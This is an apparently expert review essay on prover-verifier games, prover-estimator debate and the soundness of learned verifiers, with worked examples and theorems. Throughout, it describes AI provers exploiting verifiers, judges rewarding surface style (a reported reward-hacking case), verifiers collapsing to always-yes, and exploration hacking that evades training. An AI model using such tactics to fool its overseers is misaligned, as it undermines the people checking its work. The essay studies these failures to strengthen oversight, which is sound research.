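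In iterative Goodharting, each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, which generally took longer in later rounds. The resulting verifiers were sometimes, but not always, better than before at withstanding attacks based on the other two rewards. A small pilot study, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the solutions.

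### Tells

A verifier can learn to recognise which role wrote a solution without learning to check the mathematics. Suppose 95% of the helpful role's solutions are correct, compared with 5% of the sneaky role's. Suppose also that the helpful role always numbers its steps and the sneaky role never does. A verifier that accepts only solutions with numbered steps is then right 95% of the time. But the numbering only correlates with correctness, so a sneaky prover can get incorrect solutions accepted by numbering its steps.

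Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model, a discriminator, to identify whether the helpful or the sneaky role wrote a solution. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Under signed relative convincingness, the AUC came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. Under the correctness-gated reward, the discriminator could tell the roles apart in every round.

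This fits their hypothesis that separation hinders training. If style alone predicts correctness in the training mix, the verifier can do well without learning anything harder, and the next sneaky prover can succeed by changing its style. But the two rewards differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that separation caused the worse results. An AUC of 0.5 also rules out only cues that a very small model can learn from a small sample, and a larger verifier could rely on subtler ones.

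### Checking graphs and programs

Hammond and Adam-Day compared several protocols on two tasks. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were the same apart from their labels. The players learned by independent PPO, in which each player treats the other as part of its environment. This is the reinforcement-learning counterpart of gradient play.

Training each player without accounting for the other's reactions worked well for the protocol in which one prover and one verifier exchange several messages. Verifiers that were too small to solve the task alone gained the most. The verifier has a simple strategy in this protocol, which is to pick a point in one graph and ask the prover to find its match in the other. If the prover can do so, the graphs are probably the same. In the original prover-verifier game, the verifier can't ask questions, so it can't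 use this strategy, and performance didn't improve. Players that ignored each other's reactions could therefore find a good protocol, but only when the rules made it easy to learn.

The other task was to decide whether a Python program met its specification. For each programming problem, Hammond and Adam-Day took two solutions and had a language model insert a subtle bug into one of them. GPT-4o played the provers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini played the verifiers. Both were trained through eight rounds of expert iteration, which fine-tunes models on their own successful attempts at a task. Each round of fine-tuning started from scratch and used attempts from all previous rounds. This is closer to fictitious play than Kirchner and colleagues' procedure, although copying successful attempts isn't the same as finding a best response.

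Every protocol beat a verifier trained alone, and the best two, one with a single prover and the other with two cooperating provers, improved accuracy by about 11%. But expert iteration made some verifiers accept programs less and less often, especially the verifier trained alone and the one judging a debate between two provers.

The cause was the choice of training examples. Suppose half the programs are correct, and the verifier accepts 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the buggy ones. It then judges correctly in 60% of all cases, accepting a correct program in 15% and rejecting a buggy one in 45%. These correct judgments become the training examples for the next round, so only a quarter of the examples are acceptances, even though half the programs are correct. A verifier fine-tuned on them learns to reject when uncertain.

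To fix this, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's guess with the true label in some of the attempts, and reduced that share over time. Verifiers then accepted programs much more often. The number of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts also fell under every protocol. Average accuracy rose a lot for the verifier trained alone, but hardly changed for the protocols with provers, improving for some and worsening for others. Part of the original 11% gain may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

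Hammond and Adam-Day recommend methods for finding Stackelberg equilibria, but these experiments don't test whether those methods work. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that they didn't use the methods on the graph task, or reinforcement learning on the code task.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover has to both find the right answer and explain it clearly. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* gives these two tasks to separate models. A solver trains only to get answers right, and its weights then stay fixed. A faithful translator keeps the solver's answer but rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. A sneaky translator sees the solver's solution and the true answer, and writes a convincing solution with a wrong answer. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

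The accompanying theorem has the same form as Kirchner and colleagues' result. The verifier-leading equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. Completeness is easier to achieve here because it requires the verifier to accept the translator's correct solutions but doesn't require the translator to solve every problem. If the solver is wrong, a faithful translator will be wrong too, and a sound verifier will reject its solution.

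In the theorem's game, the faithful translator also tries to make the solver's wrong answers convincing, so the verifier faces attacks from it too. In the experiment, however, when the solver is wrong, a faithful translation that scores one standard deviation above average earns −1, while any below-average translation earns −2. The translator does best by scoring just above average, so the reward gives it little incentive to find strong attacks.

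The solver and translators used Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier used a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On 1,024 test problems in school mathematics, the results were:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the division of labour preserves accuracy. The design almost guarantees this, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's answer and an instruction to end with it. The researchers didn't test the translations on people to see whether they are easy to check, which is the harder question.

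One printed example gives reason for doubt. The task is to find the total number of books a library lends over two days if it lends 42 on the first and three times as many on the second. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator calculates that the library lent 126 books on the second day, then gives the correct answer, 168. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same steps but answers 126. The faithful translator's solution is shorter than it was before training, but it no longer shows the addition, which separates the right answer from the wrong one.

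The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven. That run stopped at round 4, when the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's score within its limit of eight passes through the data. Its prover also could not reason before writing its solution, which the paper acknowledges could be another main cause of the low score. Kirchner and colleagues found a smaller legibility tax in their own work, with about 60% accuracy against 80% for a model trained only for correctness.

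The published training curves for the decoupled game cover two rounds. The sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second, as in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. The verifier's training mix kept solutions from past translators, but each round had twice the weight of the one before, so the latest round always made up just over half the mix. In the earlier example with short and long solutions, that weighting would make the verifier easier to exploit. The sneaky prover would keep scoring about 0.6, whereas its score settles towards 0.5 when all rounds count equally. Recent attacks may still be more useful training material when they are also more sophisticated.

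### When the verifier stops judging

Researchers have also trained generators and verifiers together to improve a model's reasoning, without giving the generator a sneaky role. Their purpose differs from that of a prover-verifier game, but they too must keep a learned verifier useful as the generator changes.

*RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training a generator that solves mathematics problems step by step and a verifier that judges each step and the final answer. In early experiments, the verifier soon labelled every solution incorrect, which the paper calls a "trivial but locally stable solution". Most of the generator's early solutions were wrong, so rejecting them all earned the verifier a high reward. The receivers in Huttegger's signalling games similarly settled on a single response when one state was far more common than the other. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this problem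 by giving their verifier equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

*RL Tango* addressed this by weighting correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency, so that the rarer kind counted more. If only 10% of solutions are correct, each correct one counts three times as much as an incorrect one, which raises the correct solutions' share of the total weight from 10% to 25%. The verifier also trained alone for 40 steps before it began to guide the generator.

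Throughout training, the verifier's reward depended on whether its final judgement matched the known answer, and the generator got a separate reward for being correct. The generator's reward for a favourable judgement from the verifier started at a tenth of the total weight and shrank to a thousandth, to leave less room for exploitation later in training. This design makes the generator less dependent on the verifier than a prover is.

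Freezing one player showed why both need to learn. On a simple task of joining the last letters of words, a generator paired with a frozen verifier made no progress for 20 training steps because the verifier's feedback on individual solution steps was misleading. The generator ended up less accurate than one trained with no verifier. When the generator was frozen instead, the verifier improved at first and then levelled off because it saw no new kinds of solution.

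The opposite failure can happen when one model is both prover and verifier. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. The model judged its own responses against a checklist, and its reward depended on how many items it judged satisfied. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark that uses fixed rules to check whether responses follow such instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The researchers attribute the drop to "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves nearly everything.

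A prover with its own weights can raise its reward only by writing something the verifier already scores highly. When the two share weights, training can also raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient, and the reward doesn't favour better responses over leniency. Dash and colleagues also ran a version with a fixed copy of the initial model as the verifier. After 200 steps, the score was almost unchanged at 73.8%. The runs differ in length, but this suggests that the collapse happened because the verifier changed along with the generator, and that a weak verifier alone wasn't enough to cause it.

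Three additions stabilised training: examples with known labels, recent responses that the model had judged repeatedly, and a penalty on "yes" votes for responses that failed some part of the checklist. With all three, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. It reached between 82% and 84% after 200 steps with larger external verifiers, which stayed fixed during training.

*V1* (2026), which trains one model both to write code and to compare pairs of solutions, describes two other ways training can fail. The verifier can give every solution a middling score, which is safe when it is unsure. The generator can also start producing empty or obviously wrong programs, because these are easy to judge and raise the verifier's reward. The generator and verifier then cooperate without solving the task, much like the selector and predictor that settled on a private code.

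### Keeping the verifier anchored

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write and check mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer isn't enough. Experts scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier earned more reward the closer it came to their scores. It could therefore earn reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues used expert ratings of the verifier's reports to train a second checker, which judged whether the reported flaws were real. They multiplied the verifier's reward for accurate scoring by the second checker's rating, so a correct score could still earn nothing if the flaw was invented. The checker's average quality rating for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed equally accurate.

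Training alternated between the verifier and the generator, and each new generator started from the verifier's weights. The generator's reward still came from a separate verifier, so the generator couldn't raise it by judging its own proofs more leniently. Self-assessment needed special care because a generator that judged its own proof in the same response tended to call it correct even when the external verifier easily found flaws. The main text reports no collapse like the one in *RL Tango* or *Soft-SVeRL*.

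As the proofs became harder, labelling them by hand took too long, so in the last two rounds the researchers labelled each proof using many automated analyses. They gave a proof a low score only if enough analyses found flaws that the second checker confirmed, and full marks only if no analysis found a genuine flaw. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, sixteen independent analyses all miss it only 3% of the time. But if every analysis is unable to detect the same flaw, repetition doesn't help, and the bad proof goes into the next training set with full marks. In spot checks, the automated labels agreed well with the experts' labels.

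The AI company MiniMax trained its M3 model to write proofs using rewards from a panel of existing frontier models, according to the company's own paper, *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It trained M3's ability to verify proofs separately, on the panel's past verdicts. This is therefore not a game between two learners, and the reward verifier can't drift in response to the prover. *MaxProof* reports that M3, helped by an extensive search over candidate proofs, scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

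A fixed verifier can still be exploited, as MiniMax found with its previous model, M2, when a single judge supplied the reward. The share of solutions that scored high in training but low with an independent judge rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. Over the same period:

- the visible solutions grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters
- headings such as "Step 1" and "Verification" spread to 70–80% of solutions
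- the share that began with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%

The prover learned these telltale signs without being assigned a sneaky role. The judge favoured certain surface features, and training led the prover to produce more of them.

For M3, MiniMax used another model to rewrite every solution in a standard format before judging it, which removes many stylistic cues that could sway a judge. Three differently configured judges then scored the solution, and the lowest score counted. If each judge wrongly passes 10% of bad proofs and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent, the panel passes only 0.1% of the bad proofs but rejects 27% of the good ones. MiniMax accepted the extra false rejections because it considers false acceptances more dangerous in long training runs.

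Some independent evidence supports this choice. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studied an agent for which the correct reward at every step was known exactly, and deliberately corrupted the verifier that trained it. For the same amount of corruption, a verifier that accepted too much did more damage than one that rejected too much. The paper also cites an experiment on school mathematics that found the opposite when the errors were random: wrongful rejections did more harm than wrongful acceptances. The two results may be compatible, since a prover can learn to exploit wrongful acceptances that follow a pattern but not ones that occur at random.

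## A protocol in which the prover leads

The original prover-verifier game is sound only if the verifier commits first. In prover-estimator debate, the prover commits first, but honest answers can be the equilibrium because the payoffs are different. One AI system, the prover, argues for an answer, and a second system of similar ability, the estimator, judges how likely each part of the argument is to be true. At the end, a human judge decides only one small claim.

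### Flaws that are too costly to find

In earlier debate protocols, one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the other picks the one it thinks is false. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting the claim so that nobody can tell where the flaw is.

Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and a debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows the opponent that the number isn't prime. But to win, the opponent must pick the range that contains the factor, which can take far more computing power than either debater has.

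Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020 after it came up in debates between people. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare it to reviewing code with all the logic for a task in one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are.

### How a debate runs

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out the following steps:

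1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability, which can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with that subclaim as the new claim.
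5. After the last split, the prover says which way the estimate for its chosen subclaim is wrong, and the judge decides whether the subclaim is true.

Each round compares the estimator's probability for a claim, $p$, with a value $v$ that is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. Until the last round, $v$ comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the subclaims: the protocol draws each subclaim as true or false at random and works out whether the claim follows. In the last round, $v$ is the judge's verdict. The prover earns

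$$r^k\,s\,(v-p),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The number of rounds still to come is $k$, and $r$ is less than 1, so the stakes rise every round. With $d$ splits, the prover also gets an opening reward of $r^{d+1}$ times the probability that the estimator gave to its answer. The estimator's payoff is the negative of the prover's, which makes the game zero-sum.

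Suppose an honest prover defends a true claim with three pieces of evidence, any two of which are enough. All three are true, there is one split, and $r=2/3$. The prover's average payoffs are:

| Estimator's probabilities | Opening reward | Reward after the split | Reward after the verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the claim, 1 for each piece | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 for the claim, 1 for each piece | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
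| 0.4 for the claim, 0.6 for each piece | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

In the second row, the estimator's estimates contradict each other. In the third row, they are consistent because the estimator reports that two of the pieces fail together 60% of the time, but the judge's verdict reveals the error. In both cases the prover gains, and the estimator would have done better by giving honest estimates.

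This stops working if the argument needs all three pieces. The estimator can then assign a probability of 0.4 to the claim and 0.8 to each piece, so small errors about the pieces add up to a large error about the claim. These probabilities are consistent if there is a 60% chance that exactly one piece fails. The prover gets only 0.20 from the verdict and 0.38 in total, so the estimator gains by lying.

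### What the theorems guarantee

The protocol therefore needs a condition called stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if errors of at most $\epsilon$ in the probabilities of its subclaims can change the probability of the main claim by at most $\rho\epsilon$. For a claim that rests on nine true subclaims, $\rho$ is 9 if the claim needs all of them and 1.8 if it needs only a majority. Setting $r=1/\rho$ raises the stakes fast enough to offset the growth in errors.

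The completeness theorem assumes that the prover has a $\rho$-stable argument and the right answer to the question and to every subclaim. An honest prover then earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, no matter how powerful the estimator is.

The soundness theorem needs neither assumption. For every prover, some estimator of limited size holds the prover's average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

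where $\eta$ can be as small as desired if the estimator is allowed more computation.

In the prime-number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and give each range a 0.9 chance of being clear. If the prover picks a range at random and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, before scaling by the stakes. Its average gain is zero, and the same is true if it says "too high". The estimator doesn't have to find the range that contains the factor, because the prover can't find it either.

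Together the theorems imply that an honest prover does best. If the completeness assumptions each fail on at most a share $\epsilon$ of questions, the prover answers fewer than $5\epsilon$ of them wrongly in every sufficiently close approximation to a prover-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. (The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found and fixed it.)

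These results concern which strategies exist. The proof constructs the estimator by starting with uniform guesses and correcting them wherever the prover's own abilities would reveal an error. Each correction requires the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure on hard questions, as the paper notes. The estimator's size also grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 134 million for nine.

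The reward for honesty may also be hard to detect in training. With five splits, the guaranteed payoff is about 1/34 if each claim needs a majority of nine subclaims, but 1/531,441 if each needs all nine.

The stability requirement also limits which honest arguments the protocol can accept. A long mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, so it is very unstable, and an honest prover with no better argument will lose. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. Barnes had always seen the problem as telling honest arguments apart from dishonest ones that look the same, and a protocol can be sound by rejecting both. Irving agreed that the paper doesn't settle how often this matters in practice, and added that the estimator needs the information the prover has. The theorem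 provides for this by giving the estimator access to the prover's strategy, but a much stronger prover could make arguments that a separately trained estimator can't assess.

### Why the prover can lead here

The proof constructs the estimator in response to a particular prover, so the prover has to commit first. If the estimator committed first, it would need probabilities that no prover could fault, and the proof doesn't show that an estimator of limited size can have them. Committing first doesn't harm an honest prover, because its guarantee holds against every estimator.

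In the simpler game, log loss led a prover that committed first to "flood the zone", because the prover had to defend false claims as well as true ones. In prover-estimator debate, the prover chooses which answer to defend, so it can be rewarded for answering that a false claim is false. A prover that answers at random, without revealing what it knows, is right half the time, so a good estimator can limit its payoff to about half that of an honest prover.

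Because this game is zero-sum, the response term in the prover's gradient vanishes once the estimator is at a smooth best response. A prover that updates slowly can therefore lead, unlike in the binary erasure channel. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* accordingly recommends several estimator updates for each prover update.

### An attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails* with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models debated answers to multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test whose passages often run to several thousand words. Larger commercial models took the place of the human judge.

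The estimator and the prover started as copies of the same model. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration, training it to match the judge's labels for the subclaims. They updated the prover every fifth iteration by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from its starting policy.

Neither player learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's policy hardly changed during training. With the larger models, the estimator's errors still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout, even though it had the passage.

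Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium don't reliably become equilibria that gradient training can learn. Their results don't show that the players converged to degenerate strategies or uninformative equilibria, as they also describe. At an equilibrium, the prover can't raise its reward by changing only its own strategy, but this prover had barely changed its strategy. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. In 100 iterations, the prover would have had only about 20 updates, each with a penalty pulling it back towards its starting point, which points to a weak learning signal. They could test for an equilibrium as Farnia and Ozdaglar did with GANs, by freezing the estimator and training the prover for much longer to see whether its reward rises.

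The experiment also played a different game from the one in the theorems. The estimator earned its reward for matching the judge's labels, not for lowering the prover's payoff, so the game wasn't zero-sum. And provers that can't produce coherent subclaims don't meet the conditions for completeness. Guan and Hou agree that their results don't refute the protocol, but they call the failure structural and say that it isn't merely a matter of scale. Their own list of limitations makes that hard to establish:

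- They had little computing power and used small models. The largest took four days to train for 120 iterations.
- The debates were shallow, with few subclaims, which excluded most of the settings where obfuscation should arise.
- They didn't measure obfuscation or build tasks with hidden flaws.
- Nothing in training directly rewarded the prover for splitting claims well.

### Whether debaters can learn from the reward

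*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives better theoretical support for the general worry. It studies debaters that don't know how the judge decides and have to learn it from verdicts. In one example, the first debater chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The judge always gives the right answer if the argument is the strong one, and gives whichever answer the second debater names if it is the weak one.

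The first debater keeps the same combination of answer and argument until that combination loses. One time in four, it starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the second debater always agrees, that combination never loses and the answer stays wrong. If the second debater always objects, the first finds the right combination after an average of 1.5 losses.

Always agreeing is optimal in this example only because the debaters minimise their worst-case loss, and every response loses to the strong argument. A debater trained on the rewards it actually received would have a reason to object. But Lechner and colleagues also give an example in which both debaters minimise their regret, which is how much worse they do than they could have done, and still get half the answers wrong in the worst case. If they cooperated, they would make at most one mistake.

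Larger models have learned from a debate reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic. A weaker model, frozen throughout, judged whether the solver's answer was correct. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained against the same judge without a critic and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers. After the peak, accuracy held up with the critic but fell without it, as the solver learned to exploit the judge.

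Kenton and colleagues also matched solvers and critics from slightly different points in training. The solver kept improving until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. After those points, neither showed clear progress or clear cycling, which is much stronger evidence of settling down than a flat reward curve. The game first needed a word limit, because without one the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. The protocol was also simpler than prover-estimator debate, since it didn't use probabilities or split claims into subclaims.

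### What the debate safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, using prover-estimator debate as the example protocol. The first of its four key claims, which they divide into three parts, is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by switching to any other policy.

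The first part is that an efficient pair of models exists at such an equilibrium, which they expect can be proved. The second is that training has reached a local equilibrium. Their evidence for this would be that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. Guan and Hou's flat curves could pass the check for diminishing returns, so the check on outputs would have to catch the failure.

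The third part, that the local equilibrium is also approximately global, has the least support. Buhl and colleagues note that equilibria are easy to compute in Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but that debate between language models isn't such a game. They have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck at a local minimum. They think the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They call this view "mostly a hunch", and they don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking.

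One proposed check is to hold the prover fixed and train the estimator further. If the prover's reward barely falls, that would count as evidence against exploration hacking. But the check works only if the estimator learns enough from the extra training. If it learned as little as Guan and Hou's estimator did, the prover's reward would barely change even if a better response existed.

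## What a trained verifier's record says about soundness

A verifier can judge 99% of claims correctly and still be unsound, because soundness has to hold for every false claim and every prover. A training record gives only average results on a sample of problems, against the few provers the verifier was trained against.

### How a prover can exploit a rare weakness

Suppose a verifier judges every claim correctly, except for one kind of false claim that it always accepts. If that kind makes up 1% of false claims, the verifier rejects about 99% of the false claims in a random test. The prover can't get a larger share accepted during training, because the researchers choose the claims. Later, the prover may be able to choose them itself. In the code task that Hammond and Adam-Day used, for example, a prover that wrote its own programs would also be choosing the claims that the verifier judges.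 If it can recognise the kind that the verifier always accepts, it can get a false claim accepted every time.

A prover that can't recognise the weak kind can still keep trying:

| Random false claims the prover submits | Chance that the verifier accepts at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out that this can happen without any intent to deceive. If a verifier tells a language model that step 4 of its solution is wrong, the model will naturally replace step 4 and try again until something passes. The verifier's average accuracy then guarantees nothing about the final solution, because the model made many attempts and the later ones may look unlike anything in the verifier's training data.

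Testing a verifier on more random claims helps only with common weaknesses. If the verifier were weak on a kind of claim that made up 0.01% of false claims, about nine out of ten tests with 1,000 false claims would contain no example of it.

### Attacking a frozen verifier

Anil and colleagues attacked frozen verifiers because accuracy during training can be misleading. A verifier may be relying on an unintended cue in the prover's messages, and it should also withstand provers more capable than the one it trained with.

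Such a test estimates the verifier's exploitability, which is how much the prover could gain by switching to its best response:

$$E_p(w_p,w_v)=\mathcal{L}_p(w_p,w_v)-\min_{w_p'}\mathcal{L}_p(w_p',w_v).$$

Nobody can compute the attacker's minimum loss for a large network, so testers use the best attack they can find. That attack's loss may be above the minimum, so the gain they measure is a lower bound on exploitability. A successful attack proves that the verifier is exploitable, but an attack may fail only because the attacker didn't find its best response.

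How close the bound comes depends on the search. In the binary erasure channel, a prover with a false claim has only 15 possible messages, so trying them all finds the verifier's worst case. On the image task, a message is a list of 32 numbers, and there are too many possible lists to try. Anil and colleagues instead started from the prover's message and used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to raise the verifier's score for "accept". This kind of search can stop too early, because a small shift of a window brings in only the neighbouring squares, and the search may never reach a more convincing patch on the other side of the image. They acknowledge that the verifier might still accept some incorrect proofs that are difficult to find.

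Kirchner and colleagues count the training steps it takes to find an exploit. This count is useful for comparing two verifiers if both face the same attacker. It doesn't measure how much damage an exploit does, and it could change if the attacker had a different reward or starting point.

A third measure is the number of individual inputs that the verifier consistently misjudges. Hammond and Adam-Day ran their trained models ten times on each test program and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. Most of their protocols did much better on this measure than a verifier trained alone, and the one with two cooperating provers did best. But the count misses many bad cases, because a program that the verifier misjudges 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of being misjudged in all ten runs. The count can also include programs by chance. If the verifier judged 1,000 programs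 by tossing a coin, it would get about one of them wrong all ten times. The provers were also the ones from training, so the test didn't include a search for a stronger attack.

The measure is still useful because verifiers with the same average accuracy can fail in different ways. Suppose two verifiers are each right 60% of the time, but the first has a 60% chance of being right on every program, while the second is always right on 60% of programs and always wrong on the rest. Running the first verifier 101 times and taking the majority verdict raises its accuracy to about 98%, but the second stays at 60% however often it runs. Hammond and Adam-Day found that training a verifier alone pushed it towards the second pattern, with its accuracies on individual programs bunched near 0% and 100%. Under most of the protocols with provers, training left the spread of accuracies largely unchanged.

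### When a low average error limits the worst one

Hammond and Adam-Day's Proposition 9 bounds how much worst-case performance a verifier can lose by training on average error. Let $W$ be the trained verifier's highest error rate on any input, and $W^*$ the lowest such figure that any verifier could achieve. With enough data, $W-W^*$ is very likely to be at most $\rho$ plus a small margin. In the case that they work out in detail,

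$$\rho=\min_{\tau}\left[(1-\varphi(\tau))\,W+\varphi(\tau)\,\tau\right],$$

where at least a share $\varphi(\tau)$ of inputs must have an error rate within $\tau$ of the worst one. For $\rho$ to be small, near-worst errors have to be common.

A rare weakness is the opposite case. If a verifier is always wrong on 1% of inputs and right on all others, then $W=1$, $\varphi$ is 0.01 and $\rho$ is 0.99. Error rates can't exceed 1, so this bound rules out almost nothing. Two verifiers show that the gap can really be that large:

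| | Error on the rare 1% | Error on the other 99% | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 100% | 0% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Verifier B | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Training on average error prefers A. Its worst error is 98.9 percentage points higher than B's, just inside the limit of 99.

A step in the proof can be more useful than the bound itself. The average error must be at least $\varphi(\tau)(W-\tau)$, so

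$$W\le\tau+\frac{\text{average error}}{\varphi(\tau)}.$$

If every weakness covered at least 1% of inputs, an average error of 0.05% would limit the worst error to about 5%. To guarantee a low worst error, the average error must be far smaller than the share of inputs covered by the rarest weakness. Testers rarely know how small that share could be, and they can't learn it from a record of random tests.

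Proposition 9 also requires the worst error in the training data to be close to the worst error anywhere. Hammond and Adam-Day prove this for inputs from a compact (roughly, bounded) space when the verifier's error changes only gradually between similar inputs. That condition is demanding in their own code task, where the median inserted bug took seven single-character edits. If a verifier accepts both the correct and the buggy version of such a program, its error goes from 0 to 1 within seven edits, an average of 1/7 per edit. To guarantee that the worst error in the data is within 0.1 of the worst error anywhere, the proof would then need a training example less than one edit away from every possible program, which means the data would have to contain every program. The dataset covered 4,877 programming problems.

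So I don't think neural verifiers for code or mathematics come close to meeting these conditions. The proposition might apply to a task with few inputs, or one where the verifier's errors vary smoothly. Even there it covers only part of soundness, because it compares inputs for a given prover and verifier, and a new prover could still be better at fooling the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day intend the result only to "gesture at the high-level conditions" under which average training is enough, and they warn against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety.

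Adding an adversary that picks the inputs doesn't remove the difficulty. Proposition 10, which covers that game, doesn't bound the worst error of a verifier trained on averages. Its proof also requires the adversary to find the very worst inputs. Such an adversary would expose verifier A immediately, but one that picked inputs at random would hit the weakness once in a hundred tries, as often as an ordinary test.

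Balcan and colleagues take a more cautious approach to learning. Suppose the learner knows that one of a million candidate verifiers is perfect. It can pick any candidate that fits about 1,700 labelled solutions and have 95% confidence that the average error is below 1%. Alternatively, it can accept a solution only if every candidate that fits the data accepts it. The perfect verifier is always among those candidates, so the learner never accepts a faulty solution, whoever wrote it.

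The risk is then that the learner rejects too many correct solutions, and more data reduces that risk. If each example problem comes with a short list of all the solutions the verifier has to accept, the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate verifiers. If there are many such solutions and the learner sees only one at random, it can grow with the number of candidates itself. For a neural network, the candidates would be all possible settings of its weights, which are too many to check one by one, and no one knows whether a perfect setting exists.

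### Verifiers that nobody trains

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train only the prover. People design the verifier as an ordinary algorithm and prove that it is sound, meaning that for every question and every wrong answer, no prover can get the answer accepted with probability above $s$. The prover is a model that learns to answer questions and to convince this verifier that its answers are right.

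Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers to a verifier. Mathematicians have a standard way to certify such an answer. Suppose the model outputs 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. The verifier checks that 18 divides both numbers and requires two integers, one to multiply each number, so that the products add up to 18. The model can give 4 and −5, because $4\times252-5\times198=18$. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. If the model had answered 9, no such pair would exist, because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

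The verifier's soundness guarantee, with error $s$, holds for every question and every prover, while the model's success rate $\beta$ is the average share of questions on which it convinces the verifier. At least $\beta-s$ of the model's answers are therefore correct. If it convinces the verifier on 90% of questions and $s$ is 1%, at least 89% of its answers are right. Establishing this doesn't require an answer key. A user with a single question can also run the verifier on the model's answer, which is more informative than the model's average accuracy.

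A prover can defeat this verifier too by trying repeatedly if $s$ is as high as 1%. But $s$ comes from the verifier's random choices, so running the check five times with fresh randomness and requiring all five to pass lowers $s$ to one in ten billion.

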